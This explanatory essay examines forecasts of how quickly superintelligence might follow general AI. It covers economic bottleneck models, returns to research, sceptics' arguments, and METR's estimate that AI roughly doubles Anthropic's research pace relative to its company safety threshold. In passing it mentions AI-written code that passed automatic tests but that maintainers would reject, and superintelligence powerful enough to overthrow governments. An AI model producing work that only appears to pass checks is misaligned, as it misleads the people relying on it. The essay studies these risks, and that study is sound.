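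His estimate of when superintelligence will arrive has changed far more. Around 2022 he guessed a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, and Patel's introduction describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government. If superintelligence does arrive that soon, and general AI did not already exist at the time of the interview, the gap between the two would be less than a year.

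Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016. Christiano once thought the slow pattern about 70% likely, but by 2026 he had reportedly lowered the figure to 40%. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that other experts have moved in the same direction. If superintelligence did arrive within a year, the slow pattern could hold only if the economy then took years to respond.

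### The slowest step sets the pace

Economists have a more direct argument for a long gap. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that essential tasks that are hard to improve, which economists call weak links, can hold back growth however good machines become at the rest.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous. If the other ten days of work are necessary and go no faster than before, the project takes ten days. That is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the automated part can make it faster. If only one day of work can't be automated, the project can go at most 100 times as fast.

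A limit on how much AI can speed up research could turn months into years. The AI 2027 forecast fits 118 years of human research into about one year. If AI could do research at no more than ten times human speed, the same work would take almost twelve years. If the limit were a hundred times human speed, it would take at least fourteen months, so a bottleneck rules out a short gap only if it keeps research well below that speed.

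The limit also depends on whether people can replace slow work with fast work. A laboratory might plan more carefully and run fewer experiments, for example. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace another at all. In their standard formula, if the slow work starts as a share *s* of the total and the elasticity σ is below 1, the greatest possible speed-up is

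(1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With *s* at 10%, an elasticity of substitution of 1/2 gives the tenfold limit in the example. The limit rises to 100 times at 2/3 and 1,000 times at 3/4, and there is no limit at 1 or above. Moderate disagreement about this elasticity can therefore lead to forecasts as far apart as a decade and a few months.

The economist William Nordhaus asked whether the whole economy was approaching such runaway growth. He looked for signs such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates in the model, but so slowly that output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060.

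These results are about economic output, though, and an AI could be better than every human at every cognitive task long before output reflected it. Hospitals and building sites may delay the benefits of superintelligence without delaying its invention. A weak link lengthens the gap only if it is in AI research itself. People who expect a short gap reply that once AI can do all the cognitive work of research, no slow human step remains. The research would still need chips and experiments, but the AIs doing it would look for ways to get more out of both.

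Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, expect weak links to matter a lot. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, they called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. In their view, AI improves along with the rest of the economy, which supplies it with chips, data and practical experience, so automated researchers inside one company would lack much of what they needed.

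In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they begin estimating dates by counting how many core abilities AI has gained over the past ten or fifteen years, and how many more it needs before it could speed up economic growth perhaps tenfold. They reject the simpler method of extrapolating from the share of the economy that AI has already automated, which would give an answer in centuries. The count depends on what qualifies as a core ability, and colleagues reached very different dates. In a discussion that Epoch AI published, Erdil agreed that his timelines were about three times as long as those of his colleague Matthew Barnett. Barnett thought his own might differ from Amodei's by a similar factor.

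Economists and AI researchers also start from different ideas of what is normal. Another Epoch AI podcast included a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035, which one speaker expected economists to call insanely high and AI people to call insanely low.

Erdil has since joined Google DeepMind, and his timelines have shortened. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is now 2040, whereas in 2025 he and Besiroglu expected general AI in 2045 or later.

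Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration that comes from better algorithms alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Such an explosion might fit ten years of progress into six months, but Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in it. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027, or perhaps a year or two later. He thinks the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly. Neither said how long the gap between the first general AI and superintelligence would be. Erdil's date of 2040 is for automating all work, which could come well after the first general AI.

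Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn made it less productive, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Someone can take a weakness in current systems seriously and still expect human or AI researchers to fix it soon.

### Doubts about an explosion of intelligence

Some sceptics reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, argued in 2017 that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems and surroundings. In his view, most human ability lies in tools, books and institutions, so a better brain on its own would achieve little. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because its results give scientists better instruments and methods,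 yet it advances at a fairly steady pace even as the number of scientists grows enormously.

The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argued the same year that intelligence has many dimensions and that no amount of thinking can replace the experiments needed to learn how the world works. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, argues that speed alone does not amount to greater intelligence, because a dog with a much faster brain would still not play chess. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls human intelligence specialised and expects progress towards smarter machines to be gradual. When he repeated in late 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do everything perfectly.

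The gap could be short even if there is no single scale of intelligence. An AI can overtake the best humans one task at a time, and the feedback loop depends on one particular skill, AI research. Kelly's point about experiments is harder to answer because it is another version of the weak-link argument.

These sceptics also don't necessarily expect general AI to be far off. By 2025, for example, Chollet had cut his forecast for it from about ten years to about five. Some of them give no estimate of the gap between general AI and superintelligence. Rejecting an explosion rules out one fast route to superintelligence, but we can't infer from that how long another route would take.

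In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on weak assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he argues that ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first, as with fish in a pond. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the researchers.

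He also warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. A well-known 1960 model fitted world population growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Bostrom illustrated an intelligence explosion with the same kind of curve, on which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

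Much of Thorstad's case depends on his high threshold for superintelligence, which is machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. At that rate, a twofold gain would take only two. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and building an AI slightly better than the best humans may need only that kind of research. His argument is much stronger against quickly reaching an AI that exceeds people as much as people exceed mice. Even then, fast growth is possible if the supply of AI researchers increases faster than good ideas become harder to find.

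Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a more concrete objection in 2014. A company like Intel is already smarter as a whole than any one person, and it uses its own chips to design better ones, yet it has not exploded. Intel can't copy its best engineer a million times, however, which is what makes the AI case different. Naam returned to the subject in September 2026, with an essay called *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

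The sceptics of late 2026 concede more than those of 2017. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the rest. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a similar position in a November 2026 essay. They expect AI to be transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see AI improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and expect people and organisations to determine how quickly its effects spread. An AI that excels only where its answers can be checked would not be superintelligent by the usual definition, so this unevenness could lengthen the gap between general AI and superintelligence. Slow adoption would mostly delay what happens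 after superintelligence arrives.

### Kurzweil's sixteen years

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in a 2024 book. By 2045 he expects people to have merged with their machines and expanded their intelligence a millionfold, which is far beyond the first superintelligence. The sixteen years between his dates are therefore not his estimate of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, though people often read them that way. If intelligence grew at a steady exponential rate over that period, the first tenfold gain would take less than three years. An AI that was merely better than the best humans at every cognitive task would presumably come even sooner.

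## Where the camps part, and the evidence

People who expect a gap of months disagree with people who expect decades mainly about whether AI research speeds itself up, how much a chip shortage would slow it down, how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, and whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. An outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one leading company has also been available since November 2026.

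### Does research compound?

Economists summarize the returns to research with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for the software's efficiency to double.

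Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the research done each month is proportional to the software's efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the total research by 2^(1/r), which means that it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled. Dividing the work by the workforce, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

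times as long as the last. Doublings speed up if r is above 1, keep a steady pace if it is exactly 1, and slow down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes three months, the totals are:

| r | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 30 months | 5 years |
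| 0.7 | 2.5 years | 13 years | about 270 years |

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many doublings separate general AI from superintelligence. That number hardly matters if r is 2, but if r is 0.7 it makes the difference between a few years and centuries. More efficient software also produces more AI workers of the same quality, rather than smarter ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent.

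Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen with how fast total research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled twice while total effort doubled once, r was 2. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth used this approach in 2025, relying heavily on earlier estimates for several areas of AI. In a follow-up, Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, ran many simulations with randomly drawn values. It let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 and assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. In these simulations, there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

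Much of that result follows from the range chosen for r. In the simulations, r was as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. With that distribution over the chosen range, r had a 58% chance of exceeding 1 before any other part of the model affected the result.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other obstacle arose, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited. Researchers have only rough measures of past effort, and r could fall once AI has used up the easier improvements.

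Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more research, while capability gains widen the range of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

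Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability but 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. In the example with a three-month first doubling, ten doublings would take about 25 months at 1.07, less than nine months at the top of the interval and almost 900 years at the bottom. The 900-year figure is unrealistic because people would add more chips long before then, but almost any gap is consistent with past data alone.

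Hardware progress could add to the acceleration from software. In a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues treat AI as one part of a network in which progress in each field helps the others. For instance, better software can help design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But if the explosion had to wait for new chip factories, the gap between general AI and superintelligence would probably be longer.

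### Do chips and experiments hold research back?

The worked example assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But they would have to share the same chips for their experiments, so how much more research they do depends largely on how far careful thought can replace training a model to test an idea.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Their basic calculation gave about 2.6, high enough for extra labour to make up for a fixed stock of chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the estimate was close to zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing.

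Both answers come from the same companies and years, so the choice between them depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models and may learn to make better ones. The historical record is also a poor guide because companies hired people and bought chips at the same time. The case that matters is a thousandfold increase in a company's research workforce with no change in its chips, and no company has done this. Tadepalli's 49% leaves this problem out because the model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those they need for experiments.

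Experiments also take time. If r were 2 in the worked example, the tenth doubling would take only four days, but a large training run can now take three months or more. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless each trip around the feedback loop keeps getting shorter. If each trip takes a fixed time, a new generation of AI can still be a bigger improvement than the one before it, but it can't arrive any sooner. Companies can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

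### Are sudden jumps common?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For measures such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, it calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump represented. By 2020 it had found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress in some measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far larger than any ship before it.

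Large jumps do happen, then, but we can't infer from the count how often. The researchers looked for jumps in technologies likely to have had them, so they found more than a random sample would have. Older records are also patchy, and a missing decade of data can make steady progress look sudden. The ten cases are good evidence that a jump to superintelligence is possible, but they do little to show that one is likely.

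Outsiders can easily misjudge how smooth AI progress is because they see only the models that companies release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When the company's unreleased models are added to the chart, progress looks faster overall. In any case, superintelligence could follow general AI quickly without a jump, as in the top row of the table, where software improves a thousandfold in ten months without one.

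### Does skill at AI research carry over?

An AI could become extremely good at AI research and still fall short of superintelligence if it remained mediocre at other things. AI has improved fastest at tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, because a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much AI research can be checked in a similar way, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

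Patel argues that better AI research will improve everything else because good learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. He also thinks researchers can measure general ability directly, for example by timing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't cheat on.

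Even programming provides evidence for Wu's side. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, looked at AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Patel's best evidence is a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. They compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. AI researchers can do that without being experts in medicine or law, so automated researchers probably could too. But the study doesn't cover the later training that teaches a model to do a job, where expert knowledge may matter more.

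If skill at AI research carries over poorly to other work, general AI will be delayed as well as superintelligence, because general AI also has to handle open-ended work. The gap between them lengthens only if AI then takes a long time to get from ordinary human ability to surpassing the best humans. That seems most likely for skills that need long practice in the real world, such as running a company or treating patients. If the definition of superintelligence includes cooking or sport, slow progress in robotics could also lengthen the gap.

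### How much faster is research already?

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures, all of which compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

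| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case the company has sped up less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The overall estimate of about twice applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR isn't sure how closely it reflects ability in the wider world.

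METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Eighty per cent of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which matches the figure that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers told METR of early signs that this might change.

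Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would be some of the best evidence yet on whether a shortage of chips limits research, but outsiders have to trust METR's account. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

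The companies' own figures support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. If the extra code is very useful, the gain is large. If it isn't, engineers would write that much more only if coding had become much faster, which METR (2026) calculates as at least 23 times as fast, and they could then spend the time they saved on other work.

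Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Surveys of its staff are less useful. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised one survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the quickest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk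 Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### When does a speed-up become an explosion?

If the pace of research doubled once and then held steady, ten years of progress would take five. That would shorten the gap between general AI and superintelligence, but it wouldn't be an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising even without extra chips or people. Anthropic's chips and staff grew throughout the period METR studied, so METR's estimate can't show whether AI progress would have kept accelerating without that growth.

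Sustaining a doubled pace may take far more than twice the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and computing power didn't grow any faster than before, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.

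Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to stop the pace from falling. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that researchers now work at about ten times their old speed. Anthropic's staff informally say twelve times, but METR has found that people are bad at judging their own speedup. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, AI must be helping even more than Cotra thinks to produce the same doubling.

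Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and colleagues are more cautious and think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

It would be most useful to know how fast AI is becoming more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. Estimates differ about tenfold, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion will happen. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, which would help show whether thinking can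 replace experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a related open problem, measuring the returns to research when growth is no longer steady.

Repeating METR's measurement a year later would also help. If Anthropic's chips and staff kept growing at the same rate and the pace rose from two to four times the old pace, compounding would be the most natural explanation. If the pace stayed at about double, AI's help would only be keeping up with the growing difficulty of the problems.
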